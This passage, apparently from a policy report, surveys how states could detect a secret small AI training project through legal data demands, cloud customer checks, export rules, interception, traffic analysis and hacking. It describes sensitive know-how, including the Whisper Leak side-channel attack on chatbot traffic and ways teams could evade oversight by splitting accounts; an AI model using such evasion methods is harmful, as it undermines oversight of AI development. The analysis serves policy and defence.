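Section 702 also allows continuing collection, through a programme called PRISM. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, described the procedure in 2014. Once NSA analysts have chosen and approved a selector, such as the Tallinn engineer's email address, the government sends it to the provider through the FBI. The provider must hand over communications to and from that address. The NSA receives them, and the CIA and FBI can receive copies of some. Collection continues until the agency drops the selector, for example because the engineer has moved to Boston.

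PRISM became public in June 2013 through documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Early reports described it as direct access to the servers of Google, Microsoft, Apple and other companies, which the companies denied. The Board's account supports their denial, since the provider receives particular selectors and supplies the matching data. A 2011 surveillance court opinion put Section 702 collection at more than 250 million internet communications a year, about nine-tenths of them from providers.

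Against an AI project, PRISM would be most useful for monitoring the people working on it. Months of their email might reveal whom the team was hiring, what it planned to buy and which training runs had failed. It is less clear whether agencies use the programme to copy rented training servers. The law covers stored files such as device backups, but public accounts of PRISM deal mainly with email, chat and similar services.

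### Data on a server in another country

Cloud companies often store customers' data outside the country where they are headquartered. In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the messages, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that Congress had never made such warrants apply abroad. The government replied that the disclosure would take place in the United States, where Microsoft's staff could retrieve the messages.

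The federal appeals court in New York agreed with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but a month later Congress passed the CLOUD Act. The government obtained a new warrant under it, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

The Act requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Control is the broadest of the three terms, and American courts disagree on what it means. Some ask whether the company has a legal right to obtain the data, others whether it could do so in practice. A Virginia company that runs a Frankfurt data centre through a subsidiary would usually meet either test. The American sales office of an Estonian cloud company might meet neither if only engineers in Tallinn can access the storage.

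The Act doesn't give American courts power over a foreign company that has no real connection with the United States. It also concerns criminal evidence, so an intelligence agency can't use it to demand data simply because a project looks important.

A company that complies with a foreign demand for data may break the law of the country where the server is. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not recognise a foreign court's demand for personal data unless an international agreement supports it, and an unlawful transfer can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. A French law of 1968 restricts the disclosure of commercial and technical information for foreign proceedings, and China requires official approval before a company hands over data to foreign authorities.

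American judges do not treat foreign laws against disclosure as a complete defence. They weigh the importance of the evidence, the interests of both countries and the penalty the company faces abroad, and they have often ordered disclosure anyway. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval, though he added that this had never happened.

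The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's companies. One with Britain took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in January 2024. They cover serious crime and do not let the foreign partner target Americans. Talks on an agreement with the European Union began in 2019.

Within the EU, the e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. Before then, a German prosecutor who wanted records from an Estonian cloud company generally had to go through the Estonian authorities. Now the prosecutor can send a European Production Order directly to the company, which normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Account records are available for any crime. Content and most traffic data require a judge's order and, with some exceptions, an offence with a maximum sentence of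 at least three years. For these kinds of data, the authorities in the provider's country usually receive a copy of the order and can refuse it on limited grounds.

Providers from outside the EU that serve European customers must appoint a representative there, and a company that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. Services that process customers' data fall under the Regulation only if storage is a defining part of the service, so a company that rents out chips and keeps no data afterwards might argue that it is exempt.

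Prosecutors could use the Regulation against someone who stole model weights, but an agency could not use it just because it was worried about the Tallinn team. Authorities can issue a production order only in criminal proceedings or to find certain convicted people who have fled. The order also covers only data the provider already has, so nobody can use it to watch a training run in progress.

### Identifying customers in advance

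All of these orders start from a known person or account. An agency that has never heard of a project would have to ask providers which of their customers might be running one. A demand for the details of everyone who rented sixteen H100s for six months would mostly return the details of innocent firms. A warrant must describe a particular place or account, so it is poorly suited to such a broad search.

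Governments have therefore considered requiring providers to check customers' identities before anyone suspects them and to report certain activities without being asked. Identity checks also make later orders for account records more useful, because if a customer gave a false name and the provider never checked it, the records will contain that false name.

In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers, so that foreign hackers could not hide behind rented servers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also called for reports on foreign customers who train powerful models. Commerce combined both measures in a proposed rule, announced on 29 January 2024 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024).

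The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required each provider to have a customer identification programme and certify it to the government every year, according to the law firm Baker Botts. American providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. Providers would have looked for the beneficial owner of a corporate customer, which the proposed rule defined as a person who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the ownership.

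Providers would have had to check the Tallinn team's identity however few chips it rented, but they wouldn't have had to report its training runs. Biden's order set an interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which sixteen H100s would need about 500 years to reach. Neither duty would have covered the three Americans in Ohio, although their provider would still have had to establish that they weren't foreign. Heim and colleagues wanted to include domestic customers too, but only those who used enough computing power for a frontier model.

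The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of a covered service had no coherent scope and that the standards for an adequate programme were too vague. It also said the proposal ignored "market realities" about which companies have access to customer information. This is a serious point when one company owns the machines, another rents them out and only a third deals with the user. The group wanted the department to develop voluntary programmes against abuse first.

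Commerce had not finished the rule by March 2025 and does not appear to have done so since. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the training reports. He left in place his own 2021 order on identity checks.

Customer checks have since returned in export control. A rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, requires as a condition of certain licences that the company receiving the chips screen users and prevent unauthorised remote access. In June, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Providers may need that permission because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids them to volunteer customers' records to the government, except in cases such as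 life-threatening emergencies. Because the bill only allows reports, it also suggests that providers had no general duty to make them at the time.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could still rent one abroad. The US export control agency decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

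The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that freedom. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a data centre can't protect itself by not asking.

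To comply, a data centre operator has to find out:

- where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters;
- whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies;
- how much computing power customers from those countries receive, at one site or across linked sites;
- whether their work qualifies for the exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop.

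Only the last of these concerns what the chips are used for. A provider needs to know what kind of model a customer is training only if the customer claims the exception. The checks must continue after the chips arrive, because a data centre that later begins supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies will need a licence. One that was already doing so before the rule appeared has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

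Small projects fall far below the threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A project with sixteen H100s would reach about 2% of it.

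The threshold applies to an aggregate, however, and Morrison Foerster identifies how the total is calculated as an issue companies should raise with the government. If the total includes all the Chinese customers at a data centre, 48 customers with sixteen H100s each would be enough to cross the threshold, and the operator would have to know about each of them. If each customer is counted separately, the operator could largely ignore customers that small.

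The rule doesn't directly help investigators find the team in Tallinn unless the team has a parent company in China or another listed country. It also doesn't appear to cover chips that have never left the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers abroad. It could help indirectly, because a provider that has built a system for tracing ownership will probably apply it to many customers, and investigators could obtain the results with an ordinary order. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

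### Where the records run out

Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of the identifying information that providers collect. They suggest enhanced checks, like those banks make, for the few customers large enough to train a frontier model. These checks can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's owners. No provider will do that for a customer who spends $32,000 a month. A provider would more likely check a card, an email address and perhaps a company registration, all of which might belong to a real firm that has nothing to do with the project.

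Even expensive customer checks can fail. *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to connect Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia chips, to past Chinese state investment through a complex network of companies. According to The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*, JPMorgan and Citigroup missed the risks when they lent $2.8 billion in 2025 to a data centre operator that did business with Megaspeed. Banks have long experience of investigating customers, but their borrower was the operator, and Megaspeed was one step removed. Cloud companies similarly tend to have little view of their resellers' customers.

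A reseller rents chips in bulk and rents them out in smaller amounts. The company that owns the machines has the reseller's billing details and the technical records of the work, while the reseller knows who the user is but may keep few logs. An agency may therefore need two orders, possibly in two countries, to link the user to the work. If the reseller is a three-person business that takes cryptocurrency and deletes its accounts every month, the order it receives may produce almost nothing. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks on customers, but it would not have covered a foreign reseller of a foreign provider.

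On peer-to-peer marketplaces, the machines belong to many separate owners, some of them private individuals with a few graphics cards. The marketplace typically has the account and payment records, while the owner has the disk. The owner may not know who the user is, how to preserve evidence, or how to answer a warrant. Some owners could read the user's files, which is a good reason for a secretive team to avoid these marketplaces.

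A team can also split its work among accounts at several providers, so that no single company sees all of it. Heim and colleagues propose standard reports that someone could combine across providers. Matching the accounts in these reports would be easiest if they shared a bank card or a login address. Without such a link, the records of two eight-chip customers at different companies look like those of two unrelated start-ups. Using both accounts at once for a single training run would create traffic between them, but moving a half-trained model from one provider to the next creates only an occasional transfer.

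The provider may be in a country that refuses to help. An American court has little power over a Chinese company with no office or assets in the United States. An American agency may still be able to see encrypted traffic entering and leaving the data centre if that traffic crosses a cable that the agency or an ally can tap.

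## Intercepting communications

A tap on that cable would pick up the traffic of the data centre's other customers along with the team's. Encryption would hide most of the content, and almost none of the traffic would relate to a secret AI project. An agency that intercepts communications therefore discards most of what passes through its equipment, and it filters best when it already knows whose messages to keep.

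### From the cable to the analyst

An agency first needs access to a link. It can tap a fibre-optic cable by diverting a small part of the light, usually at a landing station or exchange and with the operator's help. For a radio or satellite link, it needs an antenna within range of the signal. Most traffic between continents goes by cable, so what a country can intercept depends largely on geography. The Wikimedia Foundation, which sued the NSA over its surveillance, counted about 49 undersea cables reaching the United States at about 43 places, according to FPRI's *Collision Course* (2019). An email from Tallinn to California would probably cross one of them. Traffic between Tallinn and a rented server in Frankfurt would normally stay in Europe, where the NSA would need its own tap or an ally's.

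The National Academy of Sciences' *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a study that American intelligence officials requested after the Snowden leaks, divides the rest of the work into five steps:

1. Extract. Computers turn the signal into data and separate it into items such as emails, web requests and phone calls.
2. Filter. They compare each item with a description of what the agency wants. "All email to or from the Tallinn engineer's address" is a narrow description, and "all calls from Estonia to Taiwan" is a broad one.
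3. Store. The agency saves the items that match and discards the others within minutes or hours.
4. Query. An analyst searches the stored data, often for everyone who has been in touch with a particular address. With special approval, the same search can run automatically every day.
5. Report. The analyst combines the results with other intelligence and sends the findings to colleagues or policymakers.

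A modern cable mixes the data of many people, so the filter has to examine everyone's traffic on the link. The study counts data as collected only when the agency stores it, but acknowledges the opposing view that the intrusion begins when a machine first copies the signal. This disagreement would matter in a search for unknown AI projects, which would have to examine many people's traffic even if it kept very little.

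### Targeted and bulk collection

Targeted collection on a selector, such as an engineer's email address, produces a fairly small store of messages, most of them to or from people the agency has a reason to watch. In bulk collection, a significant part of the stored data concerns people who are not targets. The National Academy of Sciences treats the distinction as a matter of degree, and targeted collection becomes bulk collection if the filter is broad enough.

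The main advantage of bulk collection is that it provides a record of the past. Suppose an agency hears about the Tallinn team in the fifth month of a six-month training run. Targeted collection that starts then will miss the months when the team argued about what to build, recruited its members and bought or rented its chips. An agency with a bulk store could look back at that period, and might also find mistakes from before the team became careful, such as an enquiry to a chip dealer from a personal account.

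The study's committee concluded that no software could let targeted collection alone fully provide the same information about the past. It suggested that an agency could partly make up for this by searching what it has already collected on other targets, asking companies for their own records, or adding new targets to its filters more quickly, though none of these methods can recover messages that nobody kept.

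The committee reached this conclusion without considering whether the extra information was worth the loss of privacy. It relied on hypothetical cases in categories of use that the NSA had described, and the NSA said those categories did not cover every use. Bulk stores also have gaps. The NSA's bulk programme for American phone records held only a small percentage of phone companies' records.

An agency that lacked a first selector could try to find one by searching bulk data for a topic. In the study's example, a filter for web searches that mention "sarin" would mostly catch people of no interest to the agency. A filter for "H100" or "training run" would do much worse, because hundreds of thousands of people use these terms at work. American limits on how agencies use bulk data would also restrict such a search.

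### From one contact to a team

Analysts who have a selector can use metadata to find the people connected to it, a method called contact chaining. They list everyone who has communicated with the selector's user (one hop), then everyone who has communicated with those people (two hops).

Suppose an agency knows the email address of a dealer in Riga who has sold AI servers for cash. The dealer has written to 400 addresses in the past year. If each recipient has 100 other contacts, tracing contacts two steps from the dealer leads to as many as 40,000 people, too many to investigate. Real programmes grow the same way. In 2018 the NSA received about 434 million call records, many of them duplicates, through a phone-records programme that began with 11 targets.

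Analysts therefore look for overlaps between contact lists. The agency might also have the address of a researcher who left a leading laboratory and stopped publishing. If only one of the dealer's 400 contacts also writes to the researcher, that person deserves attention. Suppose it is the Tallinn engineer, who exchanges messages with the same four people every night. These four rarely write to the dealer or the researcher but often write to one another. The agency has now identified a possible team of five using only records of who wrote to whom. The National Academy of Sciences describes a similar search that compares a list of suspected terrorists with a list of explosives suppliers. A search for AI developers could compare lists of researchers and chip dealers.

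The method also helps when people change accounts. If the engineer starts using a new address but writes to the same four friends, the new address will share most of its contacts with the old one. The analyst needs bulk data to see this, because a filter set to the old address would not keep messages sent from the new one. If all five switch at once and use the new accounts only with one another, the old and new accounts will have no contacts in common.

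Many links between contacts are irrelevant, so analysts routinely rule out numbers such as a car mechanic's or an IT help desk's. In AI, they would have to rule out recruiters, conference organisers and the maintainers of popular software. A start-up founder may well have ordinary reasons to know both a chip dealer and a former laboratory researcher. Contact chaining can suggest that five people work together, but it cannot show what they are working on.

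A group with no known contacts is much harder to find. The three Americans in Ohio might be old school friends who have never published anything, bought their servers from a large retailer and talk in the same room. Leaving aside the laws that protect them, an agency could store their phone and email metadata and never have a reason to look at it. The NSA told the committee that three techniques account for most of its use of metadata: contact chaining, finding a target's new accounts, and checking lists of identifiers for signs of danger. All three start from an identifier that somebody has supplied. Bulk data would therefore be more useful for adding background to a lead on an AI project than for finding one.

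### What past programmes collected and found

The best public figures on the scale of Section 702 collection still date from 2011. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011) puts the total at more than 250 million internet communications a year. About 9% of these came from upstream collection, which intercepts messages as they travel through the internet's main cables and switches.

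The court based these figures on an NSA count for the first half of the year. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing of Government's Supplement to Its Submissions* (2011) lists 127,718,854 communications from providers and 13,256,067 from upstream collection. But upstream equipment collected whole "transactions", some of which contained several messages. If a selector appeared anywhere in a bundle of emails, for example, the NSA received all of them. Its analysts read a random sample of 50,440 transactions and found that about 10% contained more than one message.

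The reporter Charlie Savage (2016) pointed out in *Do the upstream v. Prism collection numbers from Judge Bates’ 2011 opinion add up?* that the 9% share might be too low for this reason. An official had once used a bundle of 15 emails as an example. If that were the average, upstream collection would have brought in about 64 million messages a year, or about 20% of the total once the roughly 255 million from providers are included. *What the NSA Collects via 702* (Schneier, 2017) reported that Savage later obtained more documents and concluded that the court's figures were wrong. The real average is not public, so the 2011 figures give only a rough idea of scale. They are also old, and ODNI's estimate of the number of targets almost quadrupled between 2013 and 2025.

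The opinion also showed how poorly the equipment separated targets from other people. The court estimated that the NSA acquired between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles a year that included at least one message between people in the United States, and perhaps 46,000 single messages of that kind. It found the rules for handling the bundles inadequate under FISA and the Fourth Amendment. It also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misstatement about the scope of a major programme. In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target's selector.

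These figures don't measure how much useful intelligence the messages contained, but the court accepted that upstream collection could obtain valuable messages that the NSA could not get any other way. For example, if a team in Tallinn ran its own mail server, no American provider would have its messages, so the NSA would have to intercept them in transit.

The yield from phone records is better documented. From 2015, American phone companies kept the records themselves, and the NSA could obtain those within two hops of a target that the surveillance court had approved. A 2020 review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) found that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI new information. The FBI looked into one person because of the first and took no further action, and it opened a foreign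 intelligence investigation because of the second. The NSA had shut the programme down in 2019 after technical problems, which included receiving records it had no authority to have.

Two members of the board blamed the type of record the programme collected, arguing that terrorists had moved from ordinary phone calls to encrypted chat applications, which it did not cover. Both members still thought contact chaining could be valuable. For instance, if a suspect and a terrorist leader both talk to the same unknown person, a second hop may reveal that this person is carrying messages between them.

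This experience is only a partial guide to a search for AI projects. Phone records would probably be even less useful, because engineers mostly communicate in writing, much of it on encrypted services. But the FBI learned so little from the reports partly because it already knew a great deal about its terrorism suspects. Agencies probably know much less about who is developing AI in small groups, so early reports could contain more new information.

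Counterterrorism investigators also have advantages that a search for AI projects would lack. After an attack, they may have a suspect's phone and a list of numbers to check, but a training run involves no comparable event. Unlike contact with a known terrorist, contact with a known AI researcher is not suspicious in itself. A search for AI projects would therefore probably turn up many unfamiliar names, and a smaller share of them would be relevant than in a counterterrorism investigation.

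A search for a hidden weapons programme may be a closer comparison. The National Academy of Sciences describes a hypothetical country that makes biological weapons under the cover of a medical institute, which also does genuine research and buys equipment online from ordinary suppliers. An agency would probably collect the whole institute's communications, including innocent scientists', and then look for contacts with a known terrorist group. It could treat a university computing department in much the same way, but it would have to know which department to watch, and contact with chip dealers would be a weaker sign of guilt than contact with terrorists.

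### What encrypted traffic reveals

In 2011, an upstream filter could often find an email address by searching passing traffic. Encryption has since made that much harder. According to Google, 95% to 99% of page visits in its Chrome browser in 2025 used HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. A tap on the engineer's line would reveal a connection to an email service but not the address or the message. An agency with legal power over the provider could still demand both, unless the team used end-to-end encryption.

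| Connection | What a tap on the user's line usually shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Website without encryption | Everything the user sends and receives | Nothing is hidden |
| Website with HTTPS | Both IP addresses, often the site's name, times and amounts of data | The page, account, text and files |
| Site behind a large host, with its name encrypted | The host's IP address, times and amounts of data | Which of the host's customers the user is visiting |
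| VPN | The VPN server's IP address, times and amounts of data | The final destination and the content |

Traffic analysis is the attempt to learn something from these remaining details. An agency does not always need a full copy of the traffic, because many network operators keep short summaries called flow records, which list the addresses, times and number of bytes. The operator of a busy network may record only one packet in a thousand, so a short email can leave no trace. But an exchange of nearly 20 GB in the INTELLECT-1 training run would take roughly 14 million packets. About 14,000 of them would appear in the sample, enough to show how much data moved and when.

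Researchers have mostly tested traffic analysis on website fingerprinting, in which software learns the pattern of packets that each website produces and tries to recognise it in encrypted traffic. By 2018, the best methods were right more than 98% of the time in laboratory tests on Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit. In 2022, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso published a more realistic test on genuine Tor traffic. Accuracy was above 95% when the software had to recognise five popular websites, but fell below 80% with 25. They concluded that the method was probably impractical for watching more than a small set of sites.

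These results do not apply directly to AI training. Regular exchanges between distant servers are far larger and last far longer than a visit to a website, so they should be easier to notice. But the software in the Tor test learned from real examples of each website, while an agency would have few examples of secret training runs and could not be sure that the next one would behave the same way. Such runs would also be extremely rare, and in a country with 10 million internet connections, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 10,000 false alarms. A team with all its chips in one room would send no training traffic between sites.

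Encrypted chatbot traffic can also offer clues about the topic of a conversation. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, so the size and timing of the encrypted packets partly reflect the text. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack, Whisper Leak, which they tested on 28 language models. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on a chosen sensitive topic, their software could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations for many of the models without any false alarms. Several AI companies then changed their services to disguise the packet sizes. Even without those changes, the method would be a poor way to find a secret project, because many students and programmers also ask how to train models.

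### Language models and the sorting of intercepts

Agencies used software to sort messages long before language models. In 2011, NSA analysts needed more than a month to review a sample of 50,440 transactions. The court then asked whether any of the 45,359 single messages were between people in the United States. Software settled most cases from technical data, leaving 4,087 messages for analysts to review, and they finished within 48 hours, according to a letter from the Department of Justice (2011). The two tasks were different, but the second shows how much time a simple automatic check can save. In 2015, the National Academy of Sciences recommended the same approach for filtering, with simple tests first and those that need more computing, such as speech recognition, only for messages that pass.

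Language models make it much cheaper to read the messages themselves. At 500 tokens each, the 250 million communications in the 2011 estimate would come to 125 billion tokens. Some small commercial models cost about 10 cents per million tokens of input in 2025, so reading them all would have cost around $12,500. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 2,000 years of full-time work. An agency would pay more than the commercial price to run a model on its own secure computers, but still far less than it would pay people to do the reading.

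A language model can also search by meaning rather than by keyword. A keyword filter for "weights", "training" and "run" would return many messages about exercise. A model could tell these from a message about a failed training run, and could recognise a discussion of one that used none of the obvious terms. This would make topic searches in bulk data much more practical, and might sometimes give an agency its first selector.

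Translation is the other large change. Estonian has only about a million speakers, so most foreign agencies probably have few people who read it well. General language models were among the best systems in the 2025 round of WMT, the main academic translation contest. With one, an analyst who knows no Estonian could read months of the Tallinn team's email and ask a linguist to check only the important passages.

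The most detailed public evidence from an intelligence service concerns Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. In March 2025, the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit had built a language model from a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. The unit wanted a system that understood spoken Arabic dialects and could answer questions about the people it was watching. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the three outlets could not establish whether the unit had begun to use it.

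In February 2025, the Associated Press described some errors made by Israel's AI tools. An intelligence officer recalled that a machine translation had confused a rocket launcher's grip with a payment, because Arabic uses the same word for both, and that the person checking it had at first missed the mistake. In another case, a system had listed school pupils as possible militants because their names were in a spreadsheet called "finals", which was an exam list. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they would still struggle with an AI team's private jokes and abbreviations, and a fluent translation gives the reader no warning that a word is wrong.

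These accounts come from anonymous officers and leaked material, and they concern a population that Israel watches closely and whose calls it can intercept on a vast scale. No agency appears to have published a measurement of how many more useful leads it gets by using language models. A small AI project would also produce much less text for the models to analyze. They could help greatly with an email account that a provider has handed over, but they cannot decrypt a message without its key. An agency without the key would have to get into one of the devices on which the team writes or reads its messages.

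## Breaking into networks and devices

Encryption protects a message on its way between two devices, but both devices have to show it in readable form. An intruder who controls the Tallinn engineer's phone can read whatever the engineer reads. A training run is exposed in the same way, because even if a server's disks are encrypted, an ordinary chip has to work on decrypted data and parameters. Intelligence agencies therefore break into the phones, laptops, servers and online services where people use their data.

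### What an intruder could learn

Access to one developer's laptop could answer questions that invoices and traffic records leave open. The training code shows what kind of model the team is building, and its settings usually include the number of parameters and the number of tokens. From these two numbers an analyst can estimate the size of the run, using a common rule of thumb for language models:

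training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, this gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. The training log shows how far the run has progressed and whether the model is still improving. Messages and plans may reveal what the team wants the model for, while metadata gives only weak evidence of this. But messages and plans can also mislead, since a student who writes about building superintelligence within months may have only two graphics cards and no method for doing it.

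Most of this evidence takes up little space. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a model's architecture is much easier to steal than its weights, and that an engineer could even leave with it memorised. A settings file may be a few kilobytes, while the weights of INTELLECT-2 are 62 GB. An agency that only wants to identify a project can therefore copy far less data than a thief who wants the model itself, and with less risk of discovery.

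The agency still has to decide whose laptop to enter, and each intrusion adds to the risk of detection. Network exploitation is therefore mostly useful for examining suspects already identified through another source. The main exception is when many suspects depend on the same service, supplier or phone company.

### Services, suppliers and phone companies

EncroChat sold encrypted phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for a six-month subscription. French gendarmes began investigating the company in 2017 because they kept finding its phones during operations against organised crime, and they learned that it used servers in France. They eventually installed a technical device that got round the encryption. Investigators obtained more than 115 million conversations from an estimated 60,000 users, and the case had led to 6,558 arrests by June 2023, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted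 criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023). EncroChat discovered the intrusion about ten weeks after the main collection began in April 2020 and told its customers to get rid of their phones.

The FBI went further and secretly ran its own encrypted messaging service, ANOM. According to *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, distributors sold more than 12,000 ANOM devices to over 300 criminal groups, and agents catalogued 27 million messages. The investigation produced about 1,200 arrests. ANOM spread by word of mouth and gained a firmer following after authorities took down a rival service, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How the FBI hoodwinked global crime networks* (2021). An account from American University says the FBI preferred to intercept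 the messages in a third country. When foreign distributors later challenged the evidence, a federal court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to them.

Both operations worked because almost every customer was a suspect. Secretive AI developers, by contrast, use the same chat applications, code-sharing sites and chip marketplaces as everyone else, so an agency that entered one of these would mostly obtain the data of people who have nothing to hide. The agency might instead set up a front company that rented out chips and asked no questions, but thrifty students and start-ups would probably outnumber the projects it was looking for.

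A state can also work through a supplier. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly took over the Swiss firm Crypto AG in 1970, and the firm sold some of its foreign customers machines whose encryption its owners could break. The BND left in 1993, and the firm went into liquidation in 2018. Swissinfo reports that messages from these machines changed the course of events such as the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. But two of Washington's main rivals, the Soviet Union and China, never bought the machines, according to Le News (2020).

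Swiss intelligence learned of the weakness in 1993 and obtained the technical details with American consent, but it still needed radio and satellite interception to get the messages. The parliamentary inquiry translated in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) warned that such knowledge can lose its value quickly.

RAND lists deliberate tampering with machine-learning tools among the ways to steal a model. Because small AI projects depend heavily on a few suppliers of chips and free software, one compromised tool could give an agency access to many projects at once. It would also expose any banks, hospitals and laboratories that used the same product, including those in the agency's own country. Something similar happened in Switzerland, where the manufacturer Omnisec sold insecure encryption equipment to federal agencies and the bank UBS.

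Phone companies offer a different kind of access. Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese hacking group, broke into at least nine major American telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon and AT&T, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the wider campaign reached more than 80 countries and over 200 targets in the United States, and that the intruders took call records and information about court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI told at least 600 organisations that the group had shown interest in their systems, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025).

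Such an intrusion would give a state searching for AI projects abroad the metadata needed for contact chaining, without a court order or a company's cooperation. Salt Typhoon also suggests that the searching state's own surveillance records could be a target. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the stolen information concerned court orders, which suggested an attempt to reach FISA surveillance programmes, although officials thought the hackers' aims were broader. If American agencies kept a list of AI developers under surveillance, a rival who stole it would learn which people were worth recruiting and which of its own projects the agencies had found.

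Good defenders can limit the damage. T-Mobile's security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity in 2024, and four of them then cut the cable of a compromised system in Bellevue, Washington, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Few small AI teams have anyone who could spend months on such a search.

### How well AI developers can defend themselves

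RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from attacks on unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND then ranked five groups of attackers by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers that the defences can probably stop | Examples of the defences |
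|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Very few people with access to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
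| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated networks for work on the weights |

The most capable states can carry out SL4-level operations more than 100 times a year, but even they seldom mount a top-priority one. A tentative lead on a small AI project would hardly justify the rarest and most expensive kind of operation, so a team would need roughly SL4 security to keep a foreign agency out. RAND's experts disagreed far more about the capabilities of states than those of criminals, and RAND thinks its own ratings may be too low because most state operations never become public.

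The largest AI companies appear to fall short of SL4. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), SL3 keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company deliberately publishes little about its defences. The ratings could therefore be too harsh, but they could also be too lenient if the outside reviews missed weaknesses.

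The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of employees' discussions about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, but the discussions might have been enough for an agency that wanted to know what the company was working on.

A team of five almost certainly has weaker defences. It has no security department and nobody to watch for odd activity at night, and its members may well keep training code and personal files on the same laptop. RAND estimated how easily each kind of attack would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences, a description that would fairly fit many small teams. A team that rents its servers gets some protection from the provider, but its members choose their own passwords, and anyone who takes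 over their accounts gets past most of the provider's defences.

A small team, however, offers few ways in. Suppose, for illustration, that a deceptive email fools 3% of the people who receive it. In a company of 1,000 people, somebody will almost certainly fall for it, but in a team of five the chance is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. An agency can try again, but five people who share a room are quite likely to compare strange emails. RAND's advice for reaching SL3 is largely to reduce the number of people with access and the number of ways into the system, and a small team does much of this without trying. For example, it may have no contractors to bribe and no job openings for a spy to apply for.

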